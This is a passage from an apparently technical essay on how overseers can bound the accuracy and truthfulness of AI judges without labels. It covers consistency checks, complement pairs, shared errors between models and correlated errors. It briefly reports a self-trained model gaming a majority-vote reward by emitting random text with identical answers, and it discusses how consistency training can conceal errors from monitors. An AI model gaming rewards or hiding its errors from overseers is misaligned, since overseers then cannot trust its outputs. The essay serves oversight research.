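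Even when the alarm goes off, the overseer can't tell which judge has failed. Suppose the requirement is 70%. If the answer key matched GPT-4's verdicts exactly, only the panel would fail, having found 10 of the 18 cases where the second answer was better. If the key matched the panel's verdicts exactly, only GPT-4 would fail, having found 3 of the 10 ties. For any judge, some possible key agrees with all its verdicts, so verdicts alone can never prove that a particular judge failed.

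With a little outside information, the overseer could prove that GPT-4 failed the 50% requirement. Knowing that the key contains seven ties would be enough, even without knowing which comparisons they were, because GPT-4's three ties could include at most 43% of them.

The tallies also omit which questions each judge said yes to. Two judges might each say yes to 50 of 100 questions but never to the same one. An alarm based on tallies would not go off, because their tallies are identical. But the judges disagree on every question, so their accuracies sum to 100% and cannot both exceed 50%. Corrada-Emmanuel describes a stronger alarm that compares judges' answers question by question and would detect this.

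The questions may also have no right answers. Human experts on MT-Bench agree with one another only about 80% of the time. The alarm shows only that no answer key exists under which all the judges meet the requirement, so the test could be at fault. An overseer who has a key but doesn't trust it can treat it as one more judge. If the alarm goes off only after the key is added, either the key or at least one of the judges is wrong.

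### Judging a model's statements

Suppose a model makes a large number of statements and several judges give a verdict on each. Prevalence, the unknown that Chen and colleagues study, is then the share of true statements, which is the model's truthfulness. With three judges, there are eight patterns of verdicts, from all accepting to all rejecting, and the overseer can see how often each occurs. In the earlier equation, p = (1 − θ) q₀ + θ q₁, p is now the distribution of verdict patterns, θ is the share of true statements, and q₀ and q₁ are the distributions for false and true statements.

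Unless we assume otherwise, q₀ and q₁ could both equal p. The right-hand side is then (1 − θ)p + θp, which equals p for every θ from 0 to 1, so truthfulness is unidentified. For example, suppose the judges unanimously accept 80% of the statements and unanimously reject the rest. They might accept 80% of the true statements and 80% of the false ones, in which case the overseer would see the same verdicts whether all of the statements were true or none were. More judges or more rewordings make the patterns longer, but the same proof applies.

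Nobody expects a competent judge's verdicts to be unrelated to the truth, so the overseer could assume that true statements get at least as many positive verdicts as false ones. Every θ from 0 to 1 is still possible under this assumption. One precise version of it is that, for any number s, a true statement is at least as likely as a false one to get s or more positive verdicts. Setting q₀ and q₁ both equal to p satisfies this, because "at least as likely" includes "equally likely".

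Requiring judges to accept true statements at a higher rate than false ones wouldn't help either, because the difference could be as small as we like. In the example, judges who accept 80.1% of true statements and 79.9% of false ones would accept 80% overall if half the statements were true, and similar figures work for any other share. The overseer needs to specify how large the difference is. If the judges accept at least 90% of true statements and at most 70% of false ones, an overall acceptance rate of 80% means between 33% and 89% of the statements are true.

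The weaker assumption does rule out the reversed key. If judges accept 90% of true statements and 20% of false ones, then under the reversed key they would accept 20% of true statements and 90% of false ones, which violates the assumption. So once some other assumption has narrowed the possibilities to two mirror-image solutions, the weaker assumption is enough to choose between them.

Real judges' verdicts are usually related to the truth, but the overseer can't see how closely. Of 1,000 responses that Chen and colleagues examined, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 classified 56%, 48% and 27% as toxic, respectively. Experts put the correct figure at 65%, so an overseer who assumed that the truth lay somewhere between the models' figures would have been wrong.

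Collecting more verdicts doesn't shrink a reliable confidence interval for θ. As long as the verdicts could be unrelated to the truth, any θ could produce the same distribution of verdicts. A procedure that includes the true θ at least 95% of the time, whatever θ is, must therefore include each value between 0 and 1 at least 95% of the time.

The possible values can be marked on a line at 0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%. If the procedure covers each mark at least 95% of the time, it covers at least 95% of the marks on average. As the marks get finer, this becomes the theorem Chen and colleagues prove, namely that the expected length of the confidence set is at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. A procedure that ignores the verdicts, reporting the whole range 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise, has an expected length of exactly 0.95. To get a shorter set on average, the overseer has to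 rule out uninformative judges, for instance by measuring their error rates on labeled statements.

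## What consistency checks can prove

An overseer with only one model can still catch some of its errors by asking questions whose correct answers constrain one another. If a model outputs "Ann is older than Ben" in one conversation and "Ben is older than Ann" in another, at least one answer is wrong, and the overseer can tell this without knowing either person's age.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this idea into a general method. The overseer picks questions x₁, …, xₙ that stand in some relation P, chosen so that their correct answers y₁, …, yₙ must stand in a relation Q:

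P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

In the example, P means that the second question swaps the names in the first, and Q means that the correct answers are not both yes. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. The overseer can then rule out every key that matches the model on all of these questions, but doesn't learn which answer is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela evaluates a position with a number from −1 (lost) to 1 (won), and people usually can't tell whether the number is right. But any amateur knows that rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the evaluation a position should get if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions and compared Leela's evaluation of each with its evaluations of seven rotated or mirrored versions. In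 about 0.09% of cases, or roughly 180 positions, the evaluations differed by more than 0.5. No matter who was winning, at least one evaluation in each of these cases was off by more than 0.25, because the true value can't be within 0.25 of two numbers that far apart.

The number of contradictions an overseer finds also depends on how hard the overseer looks. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large discrepancies when they used a search algorithm to look for positions that made Leela inconsistent, instead of choosing positions at random.

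Q isn't always a matter of logic. In another experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases it denied bail, but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse. This proves an error only if a worse record should never help a suspect get bail. That is an assumption about the law, though it is hard to dispute.

### Complement pairs

For yes/no questions, the simplest check uses a complement pair, which is two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". Suppose our overseer's 100 questions consist of 50 such pairs. The answer key then has exactly 50 yeses, so the overseer no longer has to assume the key is balanced. If the model again says yes 60 times and no 40 times, its accuracy is between 10% and 90%.

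The overseer can narrow this range by comparing the model's two answers within each pair. If the model accepts both statements or rejects both, exactly one answer is right. If it accepts one and rejects the other, both answers are right or both are wrong. Say the model accepts both statements in 20 pairs, rejects both in 10, and answers the other 20 consistently. It has exactly 30 right answers on the 30 contradictory pairs and between 0 and 40 on the consistent ones, so between 30% and 70% of its 100 answers are right.

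In general, if a model answers a share c of the pairs consistently, its accuracy a satisfies

(1 − c)/2 ≤ a ≤ (1 + c)/2.

These bounds are sharp, because either statement could be the true one in each pair, regardless of the other pairs.

We know most about the accuracy of the least consistent models. A model that contradicts itself on every pair is exactly 50% accurate. Each contradiction proves an error, so a model that contradicts itself on 10% of pairs can't be more than 95% accurate, which may be enough to refute a developer's claim of higher accuracy. But a model that never contradicts itself can have any accuracy from 0% to 100% because, as before, reversing the answer key turns a perfect score into zero.

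### Errors that two models share

Overseers often ask a second model to check the first, but this check doesn't help when both models accept the same false statement. Gorbett and colleagues use complement pairs to work out how many of these shared errors an overseer can prove without labels.

A model that accepts the false statement of a pair may either accept or reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call it a flip when the model rejects the true one. The overseer can see when a model accepts both statements, but can't tell a flip from a correct pair of answers, because in both cases the model accepts one statement and rejects the other.

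For two models, what matters is how many statements of a pair they both accept:

- **Two:** one of the statements is false, so the models certainly share an error.
- **One:** they share an error if that statement is false, and don't if it is true.
- **None:** they have not accepted the same false statement.

Out of N pairs, let n₂ be the number with two jointly accepted statements and n₁ the number with one. The share of pairs with a shared error, F, then satisfies

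n₂/N ≤ F ≤ (n₁ + n₂)/N.

Gorbett and colleagues call the lower limit the consistency floor. To prove that the bounds are sharp, we only need to find a key that produces each limit. F equals the lower limit if the jointly accepted statement is true in every pair that has exactly one, and the upper limit if it is false in every such pair. Both keys have exactly one true statement per pair and fit everything the overseer saw, so no other statistic calculated from the same answers can raise the floor without an assumption about which statements are true.

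The overseer therefore can't tell how often both models flip the same pair. When both accept the same statement and reject its complement, either both are right or both have flipped, and swapping the labels turns one case into the other without changing any answer. Gorbett and colleagues conclude that the rate of shared flips is not identified. The rate can't exceed the share of pairs on which the two models give the same consistent answers, but within those pairs it could be anything from 0% to 100%.

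In the paper's example, two models judge 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false. Both models accept the false statement in 10 pairs, so their shared error rate is 10%. In 6 of those pairs they also both accept the true statement, and this contradiction lets the overseer establish a floor of 6% without labels. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true statement, so the overseer sees only one jointly accepted statement and can't tell whether it is false.

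The upper limit depends on the remaining 90 pairs. Suppose the models both accept only the true statement in 80 of them and accept no statement in common in the last 10. The overseer sees 6 pairs with two jointly accepted statements, 84 with one and 10 with none, and can conclude only that the rate of shared error is between 6% and 90%. The overseer would have seen the same answers if the models had been wrong on those 80 pairs and right on the other 4, which would have made the rate 86%.

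The floor leaves out true statements that both models reject. An overseer could count some of these in the same way, because if both models reject both statements, they must have rejected a true one.

### How much the floor catches

Gorbett and colleagues tested the floor on 15 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. They took complement pairs from four datasets:

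- **Geometry of Truth:** 3,830 pairs of simple facts and their negations
- **BoolQ:** 3,258 pairs giving opposite answers to a yes/no question about a passage
- **RTE:** 277 pairs about whether one text follows from another
- **IMDB:** 5,000 pairs calling a film review positive or negative

The researchers took each model's verdicts from its text output and from probes trained on its activations. For the text output, they asked the model whether a statement was true and counted the statement as accepted if the model gave "yes" a probability above 50%. A "mass-mean" probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, and a "logistic" probe uses logistic regression. Training the probes required labels, but calculating the floor did not. The researchers then used the labels to count how many errors the models actually shared.

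On RTE, the median floor across pairs of models was 20.6% for text outputs, and the median rate of shared error was 32.9%. For mass-mean probes the figures were 1.4% and 12.3%, and for logistic probes 2.9% and 8.3%. The probes shared fewer errors, mostly because they were more accurate, but the floor accounted for a smaller fraction of those errors.

The text outputs had an unfair advantage here because many of the models tended to answer yes. A model that always says yes accepts both statements of every pair, so the floor catches every error that two such models share. These are real errors, but an overseer could easily notice them without a theorem. To remove the bias, Gorbett and colleagues raised the threshold for the text outputs until they accepted statements as often as the probes did. The table gives the share of all shared errors that the floor caught. Its second row uses the acceptance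 rate of the mass-mean probes.

| Source of verdicts | Geometry of Truth | BoolQ | RTE | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text outputs | 98% | 74% | 71% | 85% |
| Text outputs, bias toward yes removed | 78% | 33% | 30% | 45% |
| Mass-mean probes | 77% | 5% | 21% | 34% |
| Logistic probes | 48% | 37% | 39% | 37% |

Without the bias, the floor missed more than half of the text outputs' shared errors on every dataset except Geometry of Truth. The floor did worst with mass-mean probes on BoolQ, where it caught 5% and another 73% were shared flips. The researchers trained these probes on both statements of each pair, which encourages consistent answers. When they trained mass-mean probes on only one statement from each pair, the floor caught 20%.

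The upper limit was nearly useless. For text outputs, its median was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while the median rate of shared error was never above 33%.

An overseer who relies on agreement may care more about how often agreement is mistaken. With the bias removed, 8% to 37% of what two models' text outputs both accepted on BoolQ, RTE and IMDB was false. From the floor alone, the overseer could prove only that at least 2% to 11% was false. That is enough to show that relying on agreement is unsafe, but it understates the error rate several times over.

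All of this requires exactly one true statement in every pair. "Some of the applicants were women" and "Some of the applicants were not women" can both be true, even though they look like complements. When they are, the floor counts a shared error if two models correctly accept both. If both statements are false, the check flags a model that correctly rejects both and passes a model that wrongly accepts just one. Gorbett and colleagues warn that such pairs break the guarantee entirely. An overseer who could show that at most two of the 100 pairs in the example contained two true statements could still rely on 4 of the 6 shared errors, but showing this means checking the pairs. Gorbett and colleagues took their pairs from existing datasets, and an overseer would usually have to write new ones.

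### Training a model to be consistent

Contradictions reveal errors, so a developer might try to train a model not to contradict itself. Suppose a model knows the answers to 100 of 200 complement pairs and guesses separately on each statement in the other 100. On average, it contradicts itself on 50 of those pairs, gets both statements right in 25 and gets both wrong in 25. It is 75% accurate, and the overseer can prove 50 errors, one in each contradictory pair.

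Suppose training makes the model's two guesses in each pair consistent but teaches it no new facts. It gets both answers right in 50 of the guessed pairs and both wrong in the other 50. It is still 75% accurate, with 100 wrong answers out of 400, but the overseer can no longer prove that any answers are wrong. Consistency also no longer helps show which answers are likely to be right. Before training, the model was right on 125 of the 150 pairs it answered consistently, or 83%. Afterwards, it answers every pair consistently and is right on 75% of them, the same as its overall accuracy.

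Training a model for consistency can improve its accuracy at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model answer each problem 32 times, and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two sets of problems, the model's best accuracy on separate tests was about as good as with training on the correct answers. On a third, more difficult set, accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. The model had learned to write essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this maximizes the reward, which depends only on whether the answers match. Stopping before then would have prevented the collapse, but to decide when to stop, they suggest testing the model on a small set of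 labeled problems.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) got similar results in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* Only models specialized in mathematics improved with a majority-vote reward. A general model trained on science questions improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output.

A less dramatic failure happens when the most common answer is wrong from the start. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the reward favors the wrong one. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves that encouraging a model to explore doesn't fix this if all answers are treated alike. The model may still give the correct answer sometimes, but it will give the wrong one more often.

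Complement pairs would expose a model that always says yes, but not one that accepts whichever statement contains the word "larger". That model would be perfectly consistent about the sizes of numbers and often wrong. A reward for consistency on complement pairs would be the same for following this rule as for answering truthfully. The same ambiguity affects contrast-consistent search, a method of searching a model's activations for truth.

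An overseer might do better by keeping some checks out of training. Fluri and colleagues tried a mild version of training by instructing GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Serious inconsistencies between forecasts for an event and its negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9% of cases, but those between rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rewording check could therefore still detect inconsistency, though more thorough training might change that.

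### Does a contradiction show that a model lied?

Fluri and colleagues suggest that consistency checks might also catch lies, assuming it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. The stronger argument is that if a model with coherent, unchanging beliefs contradicts itself, it must have said something it doesn't believe.

Leaving ties aside, such a model considers exactly one statement in each complement pair more likely than not. Its beliefs therefore work like an answer key, and the earlier arithmetic applies. If the model answers a share c of pairs consistently, between (1 − c)/2 and (1 + c)/2 of its answers contradict its beliefs. The model that contradicted itself on 30 of 50 pairs would have given between 30 and 70 dishonest answers out of 100. A model that never contradicts itself could have been honest every time or lied every time, so consistency is no evidence of honesty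 even under these favorable assumptions.

Contradictions can also have causes other than lying, such as the randomness with which language models usually choose their words. If a model departs from its usual answer 10% of the time, independently on each question, it will contradict itself on 18% of complement pairs. Taken literally, Friedl and colleagues' definition counts a random slip away from the model's best guess as dishonest, but most people wouldn't call it a lie.

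For each of 29 tasks, Yagubyan (2026, *The Coin Flip Judge?*) asked two small OpenAI models 50 times which of two responses was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict on that task. Removing the deliberate randomness from the models' word choice reduced this inconsistency but did not eliminate it. The rate is probably lower in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose responses of similar quality. Some of the variation was not random, since Yagubyan also varied the order of the responses and one model tended to prefer whichever came first.

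The overseer can reduce the effect of randomness by asking a question repeatedly and taking the majority answer. In Yagubyan's data, 11 attempts were enough on average to match the majority answer from all 50 with 95% probability. But randomness is often not the main cause of inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT models exactly the same forecasting question four times, the variation accounted for less than 20% of the serious inconsistencies they had found between rewordings.

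Wording is harder to deal with. Switching to a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases Yagubyan tested. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models questions such as whether someone who is "probably" at a party "might" be there. Most models favored one answer, yes or no, regardless of the question's logic. Only 9 beat chance both when the right answer was yes and when it was no. Changing how a question expressed a negation, for example from "incorrect" to "not correct", shifted accuracy by up to 64 percentage points.

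A model that favors yes accepts both statements in many complement pairs, and one that favors no rejects both. Survey researchers call the habit of agreeing with whatever a question asserts "acquiescence bias", and they don't take it as proof that a respondent is lying. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models for this bias with 37,975 question variations, and Hasan and colleagues report that the models leaned toward no in English.

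Even recent models often mishandle negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) added "not" to questions that models had answered correctly. The models repeated their original answer in 37–71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" Claude Sonnet 5 did this about 40% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 52%. The open models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it.

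Yoon and colleagues studied four open models to find out why a model may give the same answer after "not" is added to a prompt. They found that "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens a favored alternative, such as Paris. If the original answer has strong enough support, the model still gives it. A model that answers "Madrid" both times has contradicted itself, but the most likely explanation is that its support for "Madrid" was too strong for "not" to change the answer, which doesn't involve concealing a belief.

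The remaining possibility is that the model's beliefs are inconsistent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* found that incoherence was usually small enough to remove with modest adjustments, but even a small incoherence can produce an honest contradiction. A model that gives one statement a probability of 55% and its complement 52% is following its best guess when it accepts both. The two prompts may also have given the model different beliefs, as in the cases Smith and colleagues describe.

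Smolin and Wilder add that people contradict themselves in the same ways, and that we still find it useful to say they have beliefs. In their experiments, weaker models sometimes gave answers that seemed to reflect a single belief but didn't fit together numerically, like calling an event 60% likely and then refusing a bet that would be favorable at that probability. The most capable models did this much less. A contradiction from a strong model is therefore somewhat better evidence of dishonesty, if it persists when the questions are repeated and reworded. Even then, the answers alone can't rule out incoherent beliefs, because any set of contradictory answers could be an honest report of such beliefs.

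## Assuming that errors are independent

Agreement between judges proves little if they might all make the same mistakes. An overseer can rule that out by assuming conditional independence, which means that once we know whether a statement is true, learning that one judge got it wrong doesn't change the probability that another did. With three judges, this assumption is usually enough to calculate every judge's accuracy without any labels.

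Assuming that errors are independent reduces the number of unknowns. Three judges can produce eight patterns of verdicts, whose frequencies add up to 1, so the overseer observes seven separate numbers. Without the assumption, there are 15 unknowns: seven for how often each pattern occurs among true statements, seven for false statements, and one for the share of statements that are true. With the assumption, each judge is described by two numbers, its sensitivity (the share of true statements it accepts) and its specificity (the share of false statements it rejects). That gives six unknowns for the three judges, and the share of statements that are true is the seventh.

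### Solving for three accuracies

The algebra is short if half the statements are true and each judge is as accurate on true statements as on false ones. Write +1 for "true" and −1 for "false". Let Y be the correct answer, Xᵢ the verdict of judge i, and aᵢ that judge's accuracy. The product XᵢY is +1 when the judge is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its mean is

bᵢ = aᵢ − (1 − aᵢ) = 2aᵢ − 1.

A perfect judge has b = 1, and a judge who guesses has b = 0. The overseer can't calculate b directly without knowing Y. But Y² is always 1, so Y disappears when we multiply two verdicts:

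X₁X₂ = (X₁Y)(X₂Y).

If the errors are independent, the mean of this product is b₁b₂. The overseer can find it from the verdicts alone, because it equals the rate at which the two judges agree minus the rate at which they disagree. A third judge supplies b₁b₃ and b₂b₃, and then

b₁² = (b₁b₂)(b₁b₃) / (b₂b₃).

*Fast and Three-rious* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) uses this solution to estimate the accuracy of cheap, unreliable sources of labels, such as keyword rules and crowd workers, before training a model on those labels. With more than three sources, the method solves for every trio and takes the mean or median of each source's estimates.

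Suppose the judges are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, so their values of b are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The overseer sees mean products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula gives b₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so b₁ = 0.8 and judge 1 is 90% accurate. The other two accuracies follow in the same way.

The overseer can then work out θ, the share of statements that are true. The products don't depend on θ, and judge 1's mean verdict is b₁(2θ − 1). If b₁ is 0.8 and judge 1 accepts 66% of the statements, its mean verdict is 0.32, so 2θ − 1 = 0.4 and 70% of the statements are true. When the statements come from a single model, θ is that model's truthfulness, which was unidentified before we assumed independence.

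Values of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4 would produce the same three products. They correspond to accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%, which the judges would have if the answer key were reversed. Assuming that most of the judges beat chance is enough to exclude this solution.

Two judges are not enough to determine either one's accuracy. If the overseer sees only b₁b₂ = 0.48 and assumes that both judges beat chance, b₁ could be anything from 0.48 to 1, so judge 1's accuracy is between 74% and 100%. Adding a third judge who guesses at random doesn't help, because two of the products are zero and the formula for b₁² divides zero by zero. A judge who is right 51% of the time is nearly as useless in practice. With b₂ = 0.6, the product b₂b₃ would be 0.012, which is smaller than the sampling error of about 0.03 in a mean product over 1,000 statements.

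### Origins in medicine

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses errors in patient records. It uses a latent class model, in which each item has a true category that nobody observes, and each observer has a set of probabilities for responding to each true category. The EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene describe as slow but sure, uses the current error rates to estimate how probable each category is for each item, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats.

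A year later, Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that two tests are enough if we give both to people from two populations. Each population supplies three separate frequencies, which makes six. There are also six unknowns: a false positive rate and a false negative rate for each test, and the prevalence of the disease in each population. The prevalences must differ, and each test must have the same error rates in both populations. An overseer with two judges could do the same with two sets of statements, but would have to assume that each judge has the same error rates on both sets.

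Hui and Walter compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. Their data covered 555 people from a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 from a sanatorium study in Missouri. Hui and Walter estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 71.7% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of cases and the Tine test 3.1%. In the mirror-image solution, both tests are almost always wrong and 97.3% of the school group has the disease. They excluded this solution by assuming that the Mantoux test has some practical value.

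They expected conditional independence to be reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is less obviously reasonable for two skin tests. Their estimates imply that only about one of the roughly 950 sanatorium patients with tuberculosis would have tested negative on both. If both tests had missed another 50, the model would have counted them as healthy. But among 362 patients whose tuberculosis a laboratory culture had confirmed, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%. These rates are close to the estimates, which leaves little room for shared misses.

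Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give general conditions for a unique solution, using a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three-way tables. Suppose there are r classes of statement, and write each judge's response rates as a table with one row per class. The table's Kruskal rank, I, is the largest number such that every set of that many rows is linearly independent. The solution is unique, apart from the names of the classes, if

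I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

With two classes, true and false, the ranks must add up to at least 6. A judge has rank 2 if it responds differently to true and false statements, and rank 1 if it responds to both the same way. Three judges are therefore just enough, provided that each has rank 2. The classes can differ in size, and the judges can be better at spotting true statements than false ones. Allman and colleagues call this generic identifiability because the exceptions make up a vanishingly small part of the possible values.

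The theorem requires the analyst to know the number of classes. If verdicts depend on whether a statement sounds like a textbook as well as on whether it is true, there are four classes, and the guarantee requires five yes/no judges instead of three. Even with five judges, the analyst can't tell from the solution which two of the four classes contain the true statements.

### Judges who copy the same source

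Now suppose that three judges copy all their answers from the same source, such as a website all three saw in training. The source is right 70% of the time, and each judge copies it correctly 95% of the time, making copying mistakes independently of the others. A judge is right when it copies a right answer correctly or a wrong answer incorrectly, so its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 68%. Two judges agree when both copy correctly or both miscopy, which happens 90.5% of the time. The mean product is therefore 0.905 − 0.095 = 0.81 for every pair. The formula gives b² = 0.81, so b = 0.9, and the overseer concludes that each judge is 95% accurate.

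In fact, the 95% measures how often each judge matches the source. The judges' errors are independent given the source's answer, so the verdicts fit a latent class model perfectly, but the hidden class is the source's answer rather than the true one. Adding more judges that copy the same source would not worsen the fit. The source's accuracy doesn't affect the products. If the source were right only half the time, the judges would be 50% accurate and the formula would still give 95%. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), which derives the three-test formulas for the general case, remarks that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

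The results can be even more misleading if only some of the judges share a source. Suppose the third judge instead works independently and is right 80% of the time, so that b₃ = 0.6. For the two copiers, b is 0.36. The mean product is still 0.81 for the copiers and 0.216 for each of the other pairs. The formula again gives the copiers an accuracy of 95%. For the third judge, it gives b₃² = 0.216 × 0.216 / 0.81 = 0.0576, so b₃ = 0.24 and the estimated accuracy is 62%. An overseer who relied on these estimates would trust the copiers more than the third judge, even though the third judge is more accurate.

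*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* notes that this kind of analysis would overestimate the accuracy of medical tests if all the tests were positively correlated. The study found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between different laboratory methods for detecting a genetic variant, so the assumption may be reasonable there. It is less likely to hold for language models, because they learn from much of the same text.

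### How dependent are models' errors?

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, from seven developers. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 errors on exactly the same items.

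Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes. For k judges with average error correlation φ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. As k grows, the number approaches 1/0.39, or about 2.6, so no panel with this correlation would be worth three independent judges.

The majority answer of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. If the models had made errors independently, the majority answer would have been right about 94% of the time. The models were unanimous on 319 pairs and wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

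Conditional independence requires errors to be independent among items with the same correct answer, but they are dependent there too. When Kohli looked at each correct answer separately, the panel was worth between 1.9 and 2.4 independent votes. Differences in item difficulty seem to explain only a small part of this dependence. After Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items that had divided the human annotators to a similar degree, the average correlation was only 0.06, though some items may be hard for models without being hard for people. The answer key is also questionable where the annotators disagreed, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of them gave the same answer.

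Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Kohli also combined the verdicts using Dawid and Skene's method, which was right 70.7% of the time, slightly less often than a majority vote. On three other sets of questions, it scored between 0.1 points below the majority vote and 0.8 points above it. Gorbett and colleagues, who proposed the consistency floor, used the same method to estimate how often two models accept the same false statement. On film reviews, the estimate was too low for most pairs of models.

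Choosing judges from different model families gives only limited protection against shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different developers. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger difference for mass-mean probes, whose errors on false statements had a correlation of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false statements that both models' probes accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them. For logistic probes, that share was slightly higher across families than within them.

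We can see why the effect is small by writing out the rate at which two judges accept the same false statement. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false statements and their errors have correlation ρ, the rate is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two judges each accept 20% of false statements. Both accept 4% of false statements if their errors are independent, 8.2% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.26, and 9.8% if ρ is 0.36. If ρ stays at 0.36 but one judge is replaced with another that accepts only 15% of false statements, both accept 8.1%. A modest gain in one judge's accuracy therefore helps about as much as choosing judges from different families.

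The models in these experiments are no longer the strongest, and future ones could make more independent errors, but there is little sign of that so far. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper and faster kind of judge, on grading tasks that human raters had already scored. The two kinds of judge made correlated errors, including when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including unwritten grading conventions and shared training data, but they can't tell from their data which ones are responsible.

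### Can the overseer test the assumption?

With three judges, the model has as many unknowns as observations, so there is usually nothing left over to test it with. For example, suppose three judges are equally accurate, every pair of them agrees on 80% of statements, and half the statements are true. Let the errors of each pair have correlation ρ, and let the errors follow the same pattern on true and false statements. The mean product m is then b² + ρ(1 − b²), so

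b² = (m − ρ) / (1 − ρ).

Here m is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the accuracy depends on which correlation the overseer assumes.

| Assumed correlation between errors | Accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89% |
| 0.26 | 84% |
| 0.39 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 72% |
| 0.6 | 50% |

Every row implies exactly the same frequencies for the eight patterns of verdicts. If the overseer can justify assuming a correlation between 0.26 and 0.39, the judges' accuracy is between 79% and 84%, which is a useful range. But measuring the correlation requires labels, and the verdicts can't show whether a correlation found on labeled questions also holds for unlabeled ones.

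With four judges, there are 15 separate frequencies and only nine unknowns, so the data can contradict the assumption. Suppose the panel of two copiers and one independent judge gains a fourth judge who is also independent and 80% accurate. Estimating judge 3's accuracy using the two copiers still gives 62%, but using one copier and judge 4 gives 80%. The estimates should match if all errors are independent, so the overseer now knows that some are not.

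The overseer can't tell from the verdicts which judges share errors or which are more accurate. The verdicts fit a panel where judges 1 and 2 share errors and are each 68% accurate, while judges 3 and 4 are each 80% accurate. They fit equally well if judges 3 and 4 share errors and are each 62% accurate, while judges 1 and 2 are each 95% accurate. If half the statements are true, and errors follow the same pattern on true and false ones, both explanations produce the same frequencies for all 16 patterns of verdicts.

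Researchers had begun replacing the assumption of conditional independence with models of how medical tests depend on one another. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) showed that choosing the wrong form of dependence can bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that with few tests, comparing model fit may not reveal which form is right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that two common forms of dependence are typically very difficult to distinguish with ten or fewer tests, although they give substantially different error rates.

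*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* recommends using knowledge of how the tests work to specify the dependence between their errors in advance where possible. Tests that measure the same biomarker, for instance, are likely to err together. Nobody understands language models well enough to specify the dependence this way with much confidence, so labeling a few outputs may be more practical. According to the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd's follow-up work found that a definitive diagnosis for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence.

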